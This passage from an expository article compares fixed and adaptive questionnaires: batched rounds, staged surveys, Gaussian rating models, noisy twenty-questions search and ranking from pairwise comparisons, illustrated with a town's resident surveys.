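In these rounds, the questioner must still watch the answers to know when to stop, which isn't possible with a batch of letters. If a whole batch has to go out at once, insisting on certain success can be very expensive. Suppose the town wants to reach one resident and has ten methods, costing £2, £4, £8 and so on up to £1,024. The first nine each work half the time and the last always works. Trying them in order until one works costs £20 on average. A single batch that is certain to work must include the last method, so it costs at least £1,024. With two batches, the second sent only if the first fails, the best average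 is £94. Ghuge and colleagues use a problem of this kind to show why batches need some allowance for failure.

They therefore convert their rounds into true batches that may miss the target with a small probability $\eta$. Each batch follows the round's list until its total cost reaches $r/\eta$ times the round's expected cost. By Markov's inequality, a batch is too short with probability at most $\eta/r$, so all $r$ batches are long enough with probability at least $1-\eta$. For two batches and a 5% risk, the guarantee is 40 times worse than before. With many rounds, Ghuge and colleagues avoid this loss by doubling the number of batches and allowing some to be too short.

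### Rounds when answers are correlated

For correlated answers, the bound depends on the number of *scenarios* $s$, meaning the complete lists of answers that a respondent might give. If each respondent type always answers in the same way, there are at most as many scenarios as types. Ghuge and colleagues give an $r$-round algorithm that costs at most

$$O\big(s^{1/r}(\log s+r\log Q)\big)$$

times the adaptive optimum, and a version with $2r$ rounds that costs at most $O(s^{1/r}\log(sQ))$ times the optimum.

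The score now combines the relative gain from before with the probability that the answer will differ from the one that the largest number of remaining scenarios share. Any other answer rules out at least half of the remaining scenarios. A round ends when the questioner reaches the target or when fewer than $s^{1-1/r}$ of the original $s$ scenarios remain.

The bus pass survey shows where a term like $s^{1/r}$ comes from. Suppose everyone completes each batch and the town wants to place a resident's price limit in one of 1,024 equal bands. A batch of $k$ prices divides the remaining range into $k+1$ parts. One batch needs 1,023 prices. Two batches need 31 prices each, or 62 in total, since $32\times32=1{,}024$. Three batches need 28 in total, and asking one question at a time takes 10. With $s$ bands, $r$ batches need roughly $r(s^{1/r}-1)$ questions in total.

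The lower bound for correlated answers uses a longer version of the filter question. Suppose only one of 1,024 possible follow-ups suits the respondent, and the answers to ten yes/no questions spell out its number in binary. An adaptive questioner asks these ten and then the right follow-up, 11 questions in total. In a fixed order, the ten answers can't change which follow-up comes next, so the best order skips those ten questions and goes through the follow-ups one by one. This takes 512.5 questions on average, about 47 times as many.

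But the ten yes/no questions can all go in one batch, so two rounds also need only 11 questions. For two rounds to need many questions, the problem has to be nested, so that the first ten answers determine which ten questions to ask next, and those answers determine the follow-up. With $r$ such levels, every $r$-round policy needs many questions, while $r+1$ rounds are enough. In the journal version, Ghuge and colleagues show that the cost of $r$ rounds can be at least $\Omega\big(s^{1/r}/(r\log s)\big)$ times the adaptive optimum, even with $Q=1$. Their earlier version had $r^2$ in place of $r$ in the denominator.

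*Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations* gives large gaps when the goal is instead to find $k$ "yes" answers. If the answers are independent, a fixed order can come within a constant factor of the adaptive optimum. In the paper's *graph probing* problem, $n$ hidden traits are independent, and each question gets a "yes" if at least one of two particular traits is present. Questions that share a trait are correlated, which produces the gap of order at least $\sqrt n/\log n$ mentioned earlier.

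The earlier example with blocks of identical answers fits this pattern if each block depends on one trait. Two rounds are nearly always enough in that example. The first consists of one question from each block, and the second consists of the remaining questions from a block where the answer was "yes".

When answers may be correlated in any way, the same paper finds a fixed order for this target that needs at most 4.642 times as many questions as the best fixed order. So it can be feasible to find a fixed order within a constant factor of the best one, even where every fixed order needs far more questions than an adaptive policy.

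The bounds in terms of $s$ are less useful when respondents answer inconsistently. If any combination of answers to 30 yes/no questions is possible, there are about a billion scenarios. Even for three rounds, $s^{1/3}$ is then 1,024, whereas asking all 30 questions takes at most 30 times as many questions as any policy that asks at least one.

### Choosing batches under adaptive submodularity

Esfandiari and colleagues obtain a bound that doesn't depend on the number of scenarios. They assume that the objective is adaptive submodular and that the expected gain of a question is never negative. Let $c^*$ be the expected number of questions that the best adaptive policy needs to reach $Q$, and let $\eta$ be a margin such that any value above $Q-\eta$ is already $Q$. They prove that the greedy adaptive policy needs at most

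$$(c^*+1)\log\left(\frac{nQ}{\eta}\right)+1$$

questions, where $n$ is the number available. This confirmed a conjecture by Golovin and Krause, whose original proof had an error. Esfandiari and colleagues then reach the same logarithmic guarantee with questions in batches, using on the order of $\log n\cdot\log(nQ/\eta)$ rounds.

With a budget of $k$ questions from a bank of $n$, questionnaires asked in rounds need on the order of $\log n\cdot\log k$ rounds to get within any small $\varepsilon$ of the greedy policy's guarantee of $1-1/e$. If $k$ is in the thousands, this is far fewer rounds than asking one question at a time. But with a bank of 1,000 questions and a budget of 20, the product of the two logarithms (to base 2) is about 43, which is more rounds than there are questions to ask. The result therefore gives no reason to expect that two or three rounds are enough for an ordinary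 survey.

Many practical systems use batches of equal size. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label, and it's often cheaper to send that person several at once. Chen and Krause proposed a method for this in 2013. As Esfandiari and colleagues describe it, the method needs at most a power of a logarithm times as many labels as the best policy *with the same batch size*, under a stronger form of adaptive submodularity. This guarantee doesn't cover how many more questions batching needs than asking one at a time. Later work bounded that loss by a factor that grows with a power of the batch size. For a fixed budget, Esfandiari and colleagues show that batches of size $b$ can lose a factor of order $b/\log^2 b$ in the worst case.

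### Experiments with one to thirteen rounds

In worst-case problems, the answer to one question identifies the next question to ask, but real data may lack this structure. Ghuge and colleagues tested their algorithms on real and synthetic data, with the number of rounds ranging from one to about the logarithm of the problem's size.

For set cover, Ghuge and colleagues used two social networks, one of the 1,000 Epinions members with the most outgoing links and one of 1,266 people in a dataset of Facebook messages. Selecting a person covers that person and about a tenth of the people they link to, chosen at random. The target was to cover half of the Epinions members or a quarter of the Facebook users. As a baseline, they computed the minimum-cost selection with hindsight for each of 20 simulated outcomes. No policy can beat this baseline on average.

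After a few rounds, the cost was within 50% of the hindsight figure. Using six or seven rounds lowered the cost by about 8% compared with one round, and did nearly as well as full adaptivity. The one-round order was therefore already good, even though the targets were in the hundreds and the theoretical penalty grows with the target. One likely reason is that any uncovered person counts towards the target, so the algorithm never has to find one particular person, whereas the interviewer had to find the missing opinion.

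The other experiments are closer to a questionnaire. In the *optimal decision tree* problem, the goal is to identify one of $s$ possibilities with as few tests as possible. Ghuge and colleagues used WISER, a database of which of 79 symptoms each of 415 chemicals causes. They filled in unknown entries at random to make ten datasets and treated all chemicals as equally likely. If all tests cost the same, any policy needs at least $\log_2 s$ tests on average, or about 8.7 for 415 chemicals. Their algorithm came very close to this limit with three rounds. When they gave the tests random costs between 1 and 10, the cost fell sharply over the first four rounds.

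The experiments also used 10,000 artificial possibilities with 100 tests, each positive with probability 0.2 or 0.5, depending on the dataset. Performance improved with up to six rounds and then levelled off. The 0.5 version, at least, is a weak test of adaptivity, because the results are random and any test splits the remaining possibilities about evenly, whatever the earlier results were. Running the tests in any fixed order would identify the right possibility after about 14.6 tests on average, only 10% above the lower limit of 13.3.

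Ghuge and colleagues conclude that about six rounds come close to full adaptivity. This greatly reduces waiting in large covering problems, but it helps less with a questionnaire, because someone who answers nine questions in six rounds still has to wait after almost every question. The three-round result on the chemical data is more encouraging for surveys. All these comparisons are between versions of one algorithm, so they measure how much extra rounds improve that algorithm, not the gap between the best fixed order and the best adaptive policy.

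### Surveys in two or three stages

Suppose the town replaces its phone calls about ten services with letters, each with a 1 in 10 chance of bringing back a usable account. It wants about a 95% chance of covering all ten services. If it sends everything at once, it needs 50 letters per service, or 500 in total. In two stages, it can send 15 letters per service, wait for the replies, and then send 35 more for each service that is still missing. On average, about two services are missing after the first stage, so the average total falls to 222 letters. The chance of success stays the same because every service still gets up to 50 letters.

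| Stages | Letters per uncovered service at each stage | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 500 |
| 2 | 15, 35 | 222 |
| 3 | 8, 13, 29 | 168 |
| 4 | 6, 8, 12, 24 | 145 |
| 6 | 4, 4, 5, 7, 11, 19 | 126 |
| up to 50 | 1 at a time | 99 |

The second stage saves 278 letters, the third 54 and the fourth 23. If the town would rather send 54 more letters than wait another few weeks for replies, it should stop at two stages. The batches per service also grow with each stage. Early letters go to many services that would soon be covered anyway, while later ones go only to those that still need them.

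A staged survey of individual residents works in much the same way. A fixed list needs 15 prices to place a resident's limit for the bus pass in one of 16 bands. With two stages, the town can first ask everyone about £40, £80 and £120, then ask each resident about three more prices within the £40-wide range their answers indicate. This takes six questions per resident, and the town needs only four versions of the second questionnaire. Three stages would take five questions and full adaptivity four, so two stages save nine of the 11 questions that adapting can save.

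The first stage has to include the questions that determine what to ask next, even if their answers have little value in themselves. In the complaints survey, the filter question belongs in the first stage and the matching follow-up in the second, and a third stage would add nothing. A third stage helps if the choices are nested, for example if residents first name a department, then one of its services, and then answer a detailed question that depends on the service. If the town can ask about departments and services on one form, two stages are enough.

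## When does a fixed questionnaire lose no information?

Waiting for the first answers before choosing the remaining questions gains nothing if no answer could change which questions are best. This happens when respondents give numerical ratings that depend linearly on their preferences, with normally distributed errors.

### Ratings with Gaussian errors

Suppose the town wants to know how much a resident values different features of a bus service. The resident's type is a vector of weights $w$, one for each feature. Each question describes a service by its features $x$, and the resident gives it the rating

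$$y=x^\top w+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The prior on $w$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, which holds the town's uncertainty about each weight and the correlations between weights. Put the questions in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the ratings in a vector $y$. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12(w-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(w-\mu_0)-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2 .$$

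This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is Gaussian too. The quadratic terms are $-\tfrac12 w^\top(\Sigma_0^{-1}+X^\top X/\sigma^2)w$, and they determine the covariance. The ratings appear only in the linear terms, which affect the mean. The posterior covariance and mean are therefore

$$\Sigma=\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mu=\Sigma\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top y\Big).$$

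The covariance depends on the questions but not on the answers. The information gain is $\tfrac12\log_2(\det\Sigma_0/\det\Sigma)$ bits, so the town can calculate it for any list before anyone responds. An adaptive policy may follow different paths for different residents, but each path gains as much information as a fixed list of the same questions. No path therefore gains more than the best fixed list, and the gap is 1. The same argument applies to the expected squared error of the estimated weights, which also depends only on $\Sigma$.

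The town wants to estimate two weights, one for frequent buses and one for low fares. Under the prior, the weights are independent, with means of 0 and variances of 4 and 1, respectively. The ratings have an error variance of 1. Question A describes a service that is frequent but not cheap, B one that is cheap but not frequent, and C one that is both. The town may ask two of these questions.

| Questions | Variance left, frequency | Variance left, fares | Information gain (bits) |
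|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| A and C | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.90 |
| B and C | 1.09 | 0.45 | 1.73 |

The best pair is A and C. Suppose the town asks C first. A rating of 3 moves the expected weights to 2 and 0.5, while a rating of −3 moves them to −2 and −0.5. The two ratings lead to opposite conclusions about the resident, but in both cases A would add 0.61 bits and B 0.44, so the town should ask A next. If it cared only about fares, it would choose B and C, and could again do so in advance.

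*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) cites a 1970 result that choosing each question after the previous answer leads, in the long run, to the same design as choosing the whole batch at once. In *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025), a neural network learned to choose experiments one at a time in a linear-Gaussian model, and its choices were nearly identical whatever it had observed. According to *The minimax value of outcome feedback in budget-constrained adaptive sampling* (2026), adaptive information is also no more powerful than fixed information for linear problems when performance is judged by the worst case rather than averaged over a prior, although it can be much more powerful when the conditions for this result fail.

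Surveys can break these conditions. Residents may skip questions, and the covariance depends on which ratings arrive, so the town may gain by reacting to skipped questions even though it gains nothing by reacting to the ratings themselves. A five-point scale also cuts off strong opinions. Someone who gives every service the top mark reveals little about how the services differ, and the town would learn more by describing worse services.

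Whether adapting helps also depends on the goal. If the town only wants to find a resident's favourite service, early ratings can rule out some services, making further questions about them unnecessary. *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2026) studies this kind of goal. It notes that when the options are unrelated, adapting reduces the number of trials needed in the worst case by only logarithmic factors, and examines whether linear problems allow a larger reduction.

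### Yes/no questions with a constant error rate

In the noiseless bus pass survey, a fixed list of questions about binary digits does as well as binary search. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) prove in *Twenty Questions with Noise* that such a list still matches the best adaptive policy when answers contain errors, provided that uncertainty is measured by entropy.

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and the posterior probability that a resident's limit lies in the set named by the next question is $u$. Write $h(p)$ for the entropy of a yes/no event with probability $p$. The expected information gain is

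$$h\big(u(1-\epsilon)+(1-u)\epsilon\big)-h(\epsilon).$$

The average information gained from a question is highest at $u=\tfrac12$, where it equals $C=1-h(\epsilon)$, the *capacity* of the noisy channel. For an error rate of 10%, $C$ is 0.53 bits. No question can yield more than $C$ on average, so $N$ questions yield at most $NC$.

An adaptive policy reaches this bound by always asking about the median of the posterior. After a "yes" to £80, the limit is above £80 with probability 0.9, and the median is about £116. After a "no", the median is about £44.

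The questions in the fixed list, called *dyadic*, are about the limit's binary digits in order, as they were without noise. If the limit is uniformly distributed, its digits are independent, so the set in each question still has a probability of exactly ½ after the earlier answers, right or wrong. Each question therefore gains $C$, and the list reaches $NC$ without using any answers to choose the questions.

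The proof needs several assumptions:

- The chance of each response depends only on whether the target is in the set. It can't depend on how close the target is to the boundary.
- Each error is independent of the others, so a respondent who hears the same question twice may answer differently.
- The questioner may ask about scattered ranges. With price thresholds alone, a fixed list falls behind as it does without noise.
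- The target is continuous. With only 16 price bands the digits run out after four questions, and a fifth would have to return to digits about which the questioner already knows something.

The errors need not be symmetric. If "yes" and "no" answers are unequally reliable, the best $u$ may differ from ½, and the dyadic list then splits every interval in that proportion instead of in half.

Jedynak and colleagues tried the method on about 500 noisy 65,536-pixel images, each containing a letter T. Sixteen fixed questions, one for each binary digit of the letter's row and column, left 12.3 bits of uncertainty on average, as the theory predicted. Checking the pixels in order of posterior probability then found the letter about 15 times faster than an exhaustive search.

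*Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) extends the model to several error-prone informants and finds that questioning them in turn or all together can reduce entropy equally well. But in the search studied in *Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (2014), where each question asks how many of several objects lie in a set, a greedy adaptive policy beats the dyadic list even without noise. With two objects, each dyadic question gains 1.5 bits. If the first two answers are both "one", the objects' positions are correlated, and a suitable third set makes the answers "none", "one" and "two" equally likely, which gains 1.58 bits.

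### Equal entropy, unequal error

Ten dyadic questions and ten bisection questions both gain 5.3 bits at an error rate of 10%, but their estimates differ greatly in accuracy. Chung, Sadler and colleagues (2016), in *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem*, point out that each dyadic question is about a different digit, so no later answer can correct a wrong one. A mistake about the first digit shifts the estimate by £80 and a mistake about the tenth by 16p, but both count equally towards entropy.

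For the bus pass, each digit keeps a variance of $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ after its question. With unlimited questions, the variance of the limit is

$$0.09\left(80^2+40^2+20^2+\cdots\right)=768,$$

a typical (root-mean-square) error of £27.70. Bisection gets down to £26.20 after two questions. Chung and colleagues prove that, among policies that gain the maximum information at every step, bisection also gives the largest expected fall in variance at each step, though it may not be the best policy over a whole questionnaire.

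A fixed list can produce a much smaller error if it repeats questions about the most important digits. Suppose the town uses its ten questions on the first four digits, asking about them five, three, one and one times respectively. It gains only 2.9 bits instead of 5.3, but the typical error falls from £27.70 to £12.

With repetition of this kind, the mean squared error falls exponentially in $\sqrt N$. Chung and colleagues construct a fixed list whose error falls exponentially in $N$, as it does under an adaptive scheme. Their questions protect against wrong answers by asking about combinations of digits, which suits a sensor better than a person. Even plain repetition works only if the respondent's errors are independent from one answer to the next. Someone who has misjudged what they would pay will probably give the same wrong answer again.

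### Choices between two options

A choice between two options is also a yes/no answer. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) shows that if the noise is constant and the questioner can invent any alternatives, every choice question can reduce entropy by the same maximum amount, whatever the earlier answers were. The pair of options that achieves this maximum still depends on those answers, so a fixed list isn't sufficient. When utility is linear, each pair divides the possible weights with a plane through the origin, so choice questions can't use the scattered sets of the dyadic list.

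The constant error rate is also doubtful. *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals* notes that work on noisy thresholds has typically assumed that the chance of a wrong signal is the same wherever the learner places the threshold. But people rarely get an easy choice wrong and often waver over a close one. In a *logistic* choice model, someone whose utility for the first option is higher by $d$ chooses it with probability

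$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

*Fisher information* measures how well an answer distinguishes nearby values of $d$. It is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood. If $a=1$ denotes the first option and $a=0$ the second, the slope is $a-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$.

| Utility difference $d$ | Probability $p$ | Information $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
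| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

A choice at indifference carries about 14 times as much information as one with a utility difference of 4. If $x$ is the difference between the two options' features, then $d=x^\top w$, and the posterior covariance is approximately

$$\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The ratings model has the constant $1/\sigma^2$ where this model has $p_i(1-p_i)$, which depends on the unknown weights. An answer that changes the estimate of the weights can therefore also change which pair to ask about next.

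### How much respondents differ

How much a fixed list loses depends on how much respondents' indifference points vary. Suppose these points, or limits, are normally distributed, and a resident with limit $L$ agrees to pay £$X$ for the bus pass with a logistic probability, where every £10 between $L$ and $X$ counts as one unit of utility. A fixed list gives the most information on average when every question is asked at the mean limit. An adaptive policy can't average more than 0.25 units of information per question, so dividing 0.25 by that fixed list's average gives a ceiling on the gain from adapting.

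| Standard deviation of limits | Average information at the mean price | Ceiling on the gain | Information for a resident two standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 0.236 | 1.06 | 0.197 |
| £10 | 0.207 | 1.21 | 0.105 |
| £20 | 0.151 | 1.65 | 0.018 |
| £40 | 0.091 | 2.74 | 0.0003 |

When residents are similar, one price is close to everyone's indifference point, and adapting can add at most 6%. With a standard deviation of £40, the list gives almost no information about some residents, though the average doesn't show this, and the town would do better to spread its prices out.

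Spreading the questions out loses information, and the loss can be calculated from the area under the curve $p(1-p)$, plotted against $d$, which is exactly 1. Sixteen prices spaced £10 apart, from £5 to £155, give a total information of about 1 for any resident whose limit is well inside the range. Sixteen questions at the resident's own indifference point would give $16\times0.25=4$. The standard errors are roughly £10 and £5, so the fixed list would need about 64 questions to be as precise. In general, if the limits cover a range of $W$ utility units and $W$ is well above 4, an evenly spread list needs about $W/4$ times as many questions as one that asks every question at the indifference point.

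That factor doesn't grow with the length of the questionnaire, unlike the ratio for bits in the noiseless survey. It can also look small when measured in bits, because quadrupling the Fisher information adds only $\tfrac12\log_2 4=1$ bit, whether the town asks 16 questions or 1,600.

### Uncertainty about the model

The result that the gap is 1 for ratings depends on the town knowing the prior covariance and the error variance. If it has to learn them from the answers, adapting can help again. *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes* (Krause and Guestrin, 2007) studies this problem for sensors in a river. A Gaussian process treats the values at any set of places as jointly Gaussian, with parameters that determine how strongly nearby values are correlated. If the parameters are known, researchers can choose the best places to measure in advance, as in the ratings model.

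Krause and Guestrin bound the advantage of choosing places sequentially when the parameters are unknown. The argument is short when the objective is information gain. Let $\Theta$ be the parameters, with finitely many possible values, and let $I_\theta(A)$ be the information that a set of questions $A$ gives about the weights if $\Theta=\theta$. By the chain rule, the total gain of a policy is its information about $\Theta$ plus its information about the weights given $\Theta$. The first part is at most the entropy $H(\Theta)$. In the second part the parameters are known, so no policy can beat the best fixed set for each $\theta$. The advantage over the best fixed list is therefore at most

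$$H(\Theta)+\Big[\sum_\theta P(\theta)\max_{|A|\le k}I_\theta(A)-\max_{|A|\le k}\sum_\theta P(\theta)I_\theta(A)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the loss from using one set of questions for every possible value of the parameters. If the same set is best for every value, this loss is zero and adapting can add at most $H(\Theta)$ bits, however many questions the town asks.

Suppose a survey covers five transport features and five cultural ones. Each resident cares about only one of the two groups, with equal probability, so $H(\Theta)=1$ bit. Rating a feature once gives 2 bits about its weight if the resident cares about that group and nothing otherwise. A fixed list of five ratings therefore gives 5 bits about the weights on average, however the town divides them between the groups. If the town knew the group, it would gain 10 bits, so the bracket is $10-5=5$ bits and adapting can add at most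 $5+1=6$ bits. If the town can ask for all ten ratings, the fixed list includes every useful question, so the bracket is zero and adapting can add at most 1 bit.

*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) finds a similar boundary in experiments that screen many factors for the few that matter. Once the relevant factors and the error variance are known, the model is linear and Gaussian, so adapting helps only in learning which factors matter. The paper predicts an advantage when there are fewer experiments than factors, and none once there are enough experiments to cover them all.

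## How large is the gap for rankings and utility models learned from comparisons?

A resident can rate 50 projects by answering 50 questions. People often find it easier to say which of two projects they prefer, but 50 projects form 1,225 pairs. The number of pairs a questionnaire needs depends heavily on whether the questioner can choose each pair after seeing the earlier answers.

### Sorting 50 projects

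Suppose the town wants each resident's complete ranking of the 50 projects, and residents compare projects without error. A fixed questionnaire then has to include all 1,225 pairs. If the town leaves out the question comparing the library with the museum, some resident may rank those two seventh and eighth. Every other project is above both or below both, so this resident's other 1,224 answers would be the same if the two were swapped. The town can infer a missing answer about projects further apart in a resident's ranking, because someone who prefers the library to the pool and the pool to the bandstand also prefers the library to the bandstand. But the neighbouring pairs differ from resident to resident, and the town can't know them beforehand.

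Stopping early hardly shortens the list. The town knows a ranking only after asking about all 49 neighbouring pairs, and if the pairs come in random order, this takes about 1,201 questions on average.

An adaptive questioner can build the ranking by inserting one project at a time. The resident compares the new project with the middle one of those already ranked, then with the middle one of the half that remains, and so on. For 50 projects this takes at most 237 comparisons. If all rankings are equally likely, no method can average fewer than $\log_2(50!)\approx214$, so the fixed list is between five and six times as long as the best adaptive one. For $n$ projects, the length of the fixed list grows like $n^2$, compared with $n\log n$ for the adaptive questioner.

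A second round recovers much of the difference. *Sorted Top-k in Rounds* (Braverman, Mao and Peres, 2019) studies how many comparisons are needed when only a few rounds are possible. A full ranking in $r$ rounds takes a number of comparisons of order $n^{1+1/r}$. In the first round of a simple two-round method, the resident compares a few randomly chosen projects, called *pivots*, with all the others. The pivots divide the remaining projects into groups. The second round only needs pairs within a group, because a pivot already separates projects in different groups. With six pivots, the two rounds take about 516 comparisons on average.

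If the town only wants to know each resident's favourite project, an adaptive questioner can find it with a knockout tournament of 49 comparisons. A fixed list still needs all 1,225 pairs to be certain, because any pair left out might be the resident's top two. With two rounds, the town can split the projects into ten groups of five and ask about every pair within each group, which takes 100 comparisons. It then asks about every pair of group winners, which takes another 45.

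| Goal, 50 projects | One round | Two rounds | Fully adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 1,225 | about 516 | at most 237 |
| Favourite only | 1,225 | 145 | 49 |

The two-round figures come from these simple schemes, and better ones may exist. Braverman and colleagues prove that naming the top $k$ items in order takes on the order of $n\sqrt k+n^{4/3}$ comparisons in two rounds. The second term is the number needed to find the favourite alone, and it is the larger term when $k$ is below $n^{2/3}$, or about 13 of the 50 projects. Finding a resident's top dozen in order therefore takes no more comparisons than finding the favourite, apart from a constant factor.

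The fixed lists are so long because the town insists on certainty. If it leaves out a random tenth of the 1,225 pairs, it still learns the order of all but about six pairs on average. A town that can accept a few adjacent items swapped in the ranking therefore has much less to gain from adapting its questions.

### When the projects have known positions

Real preferences rarely produce every possible ranking. Someone who likes large projects for young people will probably rank the skate park and the sports hall close together. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that each item has a known position in a space of $d$ dimensions. They also assume that each respondent has an *ideal point* in the same space and prefers items that are closer to it.

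With two dimensions, the space is a map. The points equally far from the library and the museum form a line, and the question "library or museum?" asks which side of it the ideal point is on. For 50 projects, the 1,225 such lines cut the map into 731,326 regions, each corresponding to one ranking. There are about $3\times10^{64}$ rankings of 50 unrelated projects, so almost all of them are impossible on the map. The minimum average number of comparisons falls from 214 to 19.5.

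The adaptive algorithm takes the projects in random order and compares each new one with those already ranked. It asks a question only if the line for that pair passes through the region where the ideal point must lie, and otherwise infers the answer. When $k$ projects are in place, each of the $k$ new lines cuts this region with probability of order $d/k^2$, so a new project needs on the order of $d/k$ questions on average. Summed over all the projects, this gives an average total of order $d\log n$ questions. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum.

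Jamieson and Nowak contrast this with comparisons chosen at random, showing that $m$ of the $N$ possible comparisons identify the ranking with probability at most $\binom md/\binom Nd$. For 50 projects on a map ($d = 2$), a 50% chance of identifying the ranking requires at least 867 of the 1,225 comparisons.

They draw the same conclusion for lists chosen deliberately in advance, but the theorem covers only random ones. Counting regions shows that a well-designed list can't be much shorter. On a map, $m$ lines make at most $1+m+\binom m2$ regions, and each region can identify at most one ranking. To identify half of the 731,326 rankings, any fixed list needs at least 855 comparisons. This is close to the lower bound of 867 for a random list, so the gap is due to adaptivity rather than to choosing the list at random. If the algorithm stays within twice the minimum here too, it needs fewer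 than 40.

Those 40 comparisons are an average over equally likely rankings. Even on a map, some arrangements of the items produce a region with $n-1$ sides. Confirming that a respondent's ideal point lies in such a region requires a comparison for every side, or 49 comparisons for 50 projects.

### Estimating weights instead of rankings

A ranking covers only the items in the survey. To predict what someone would think of a new project, the town needs to know how much weight that person gives to each of its features. Suppose a resident's utility is linear in two features of a bus service, frequency and low fares, with positive weights on both. Choices between options reveal only the ratio of the weights, which can be expressed as an angle between 0° and 90°. Each comparison shows whether the angle is above or below some value, just as a price question did for the bus pass limit. After ten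 comparisons, a fixed list therefore narrows the angle to an interval of 8.2° at best, while an adaptive policy narrows it to 0.09°.

Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, prove a similar contrast for ideal points in any number of dimensions. Suppose the ideal point lies somewhere in a ball of radius $R$. In $d$ dimensions, $m$ comparisons cut the ball into at most $(em/d)^d$ cells. At least one cell must have a volume no smaller than the average, and a cell of that volume contains two points that are at least

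$$\frac{2Rd}{e\,m}$$

apart. Respondents with these two ideal points would give identical answers. With five dimensions and 50 comparisons, the distance is about 7% of the radius, and the town has to double the list to halve it. This holds for *any* fixed list. Random comparisons come within a logarithmic factor of it if the items are spread out suitably, so careful design could improve the rate only slightly.

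Massimino and Davenport's adaptive scheme works in stages. After each stage, the questioner centres the next items on the current estimate and halves their spread. Each stage takes the same number of comparisons, of order $d\log d$, and halves the error. A fixed list must double in length to halve the error.

The scheme needs pairs of items whose dividing line passes close to the estimate. Massimino and Davenport can always find such a pair because they draw new items from a normal distribution around the estimate. A town with 50 real projects has only 1,225 dividing lines. Whatever order it asks the questions in, it can't locate the ideal point more precisely than the region between those lines that contains it.

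### What errors do to the advantage

How much of the gap survives errors depends on which comparisons people get wrong. Braverman and colleagues let every comparison be wrong with probability 1/3, however close or far apart the items are. The questioner may repeat a comparison, and each repetition has an independent error. To be right with probability 2/3, the questioner then needs comparisons of the following order:

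| Goal | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The top $k$, in any order | $n^2$ | $n^{4/3}$ |
| The top $k$, in order | $n^2\log k$ | $(n\sqrt k+n^{4/3})\log k$ |
| Full ranking | $n^2\log n$ | $n^{3/2}\log n$ |

Wrong answers multiply the number of questions needed by a logarithmic factor when the order of the top $k$ matters, but only by a constant when just membership matters. To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose the questioner asks about each neighbouring pair in the top $k$ only $\frac12\log_2 k$ times. Since a right answer is twice as likely as a wrong one, swapping two neighbours makes the observed answers less likely by a factor of at most $2^{\frac12\log_2k}=\sqrt k$. There are about $k$ neighbouring pairs, so the questioner will almost certainly order some of them wrongly. If only membership matters, mistakes far from the cut-off do no harm, so the questioner can repeat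 questions mainly about the few items near it.

In this error model, repeating every comparison on the order of $\log n$ times makes an exact adaptive sort reliable, with $n\log^2n$ comparisons in total. One round needs $n^2\log n$, so the ratio of one-round to adaptive comparisons still grows at least like $n/\log n$.

Further rounds help much less if the questioner only wants to know which items are in the top $k$. If the comparisons contain no errors, three rounds find these items with $n$ comparisons times a power of $\log n$. Any method needs at least order $n$ comparisons, so rounds beyond the third can save only logarithmic factors, whereas in sorting each extra round lowers the exponent of $n$.

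But people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal, so estimates of weights improve more slowly. Under the logistic choice model, even $k$ perfectly placed questions leave a standard error of about $2/\sqrt k$ units of utility. For the bus pass, with £10 to the unit, 1,600 such questions would leave a standard error of 50p, whereas ten questions answered without error narrowed the limit to a range of 16p. A fixed list's error also falls like $1/\sqrt k$, so adapting reduces the number of questions needed by only a constant factor.

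Massimino and Davenport prove their exponential rate for answers without errors and remark that the result generalizes easily to noisy ones. The rate itself can't hold under their own Gaussian noise, because errors are then most common in close comparisons and the information in each answer is bounded. An exponential rate requires people to decide close comparisons about as reliably as easy ones.

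Repeating a question doesn't help if a resident gives the same wrong answer every time. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm handles these *persistent* errors by comparing a doubtful pair indirectly. To find out whether the library ranks above the museum, it selects other projects that may lie between them, and the resident compares each one with both. If the library beats the pool and the pool beats the museum, that counts as one vote for the library. This fails for close neighbours, which have few projects between them, so the algorithm skips some items and guarantees only an approximately correct ranking.

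They tested the algorithm on human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were, ranking the other signals by their similarity to each one in turn. With a two-dimensional map, the algorithm asked about 14.5% of the pairs, and its rankings disagreed with the human judgments on 31% of all pairs. The map alone, fitted to the same judgments, disagreed on 23%, so the algorithm came fairly close to the best the map allowed. But the experiment did not compare the algorithm with a fixed list of the same length, and the algorithm started from a map that a new survey would first have to construct.

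### Finding one best alternative

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, simulated a survey in which the respondent says how many times better one alternative is than another. The logarithm of each answer equals the true difference in log-priority plus a normally distributed error. In this linear model with Gaussian errors, a fixed questionnaire loses no information about the weights. But their goal is to find the best alternative, and early answers can show which alternatives could still be the best.

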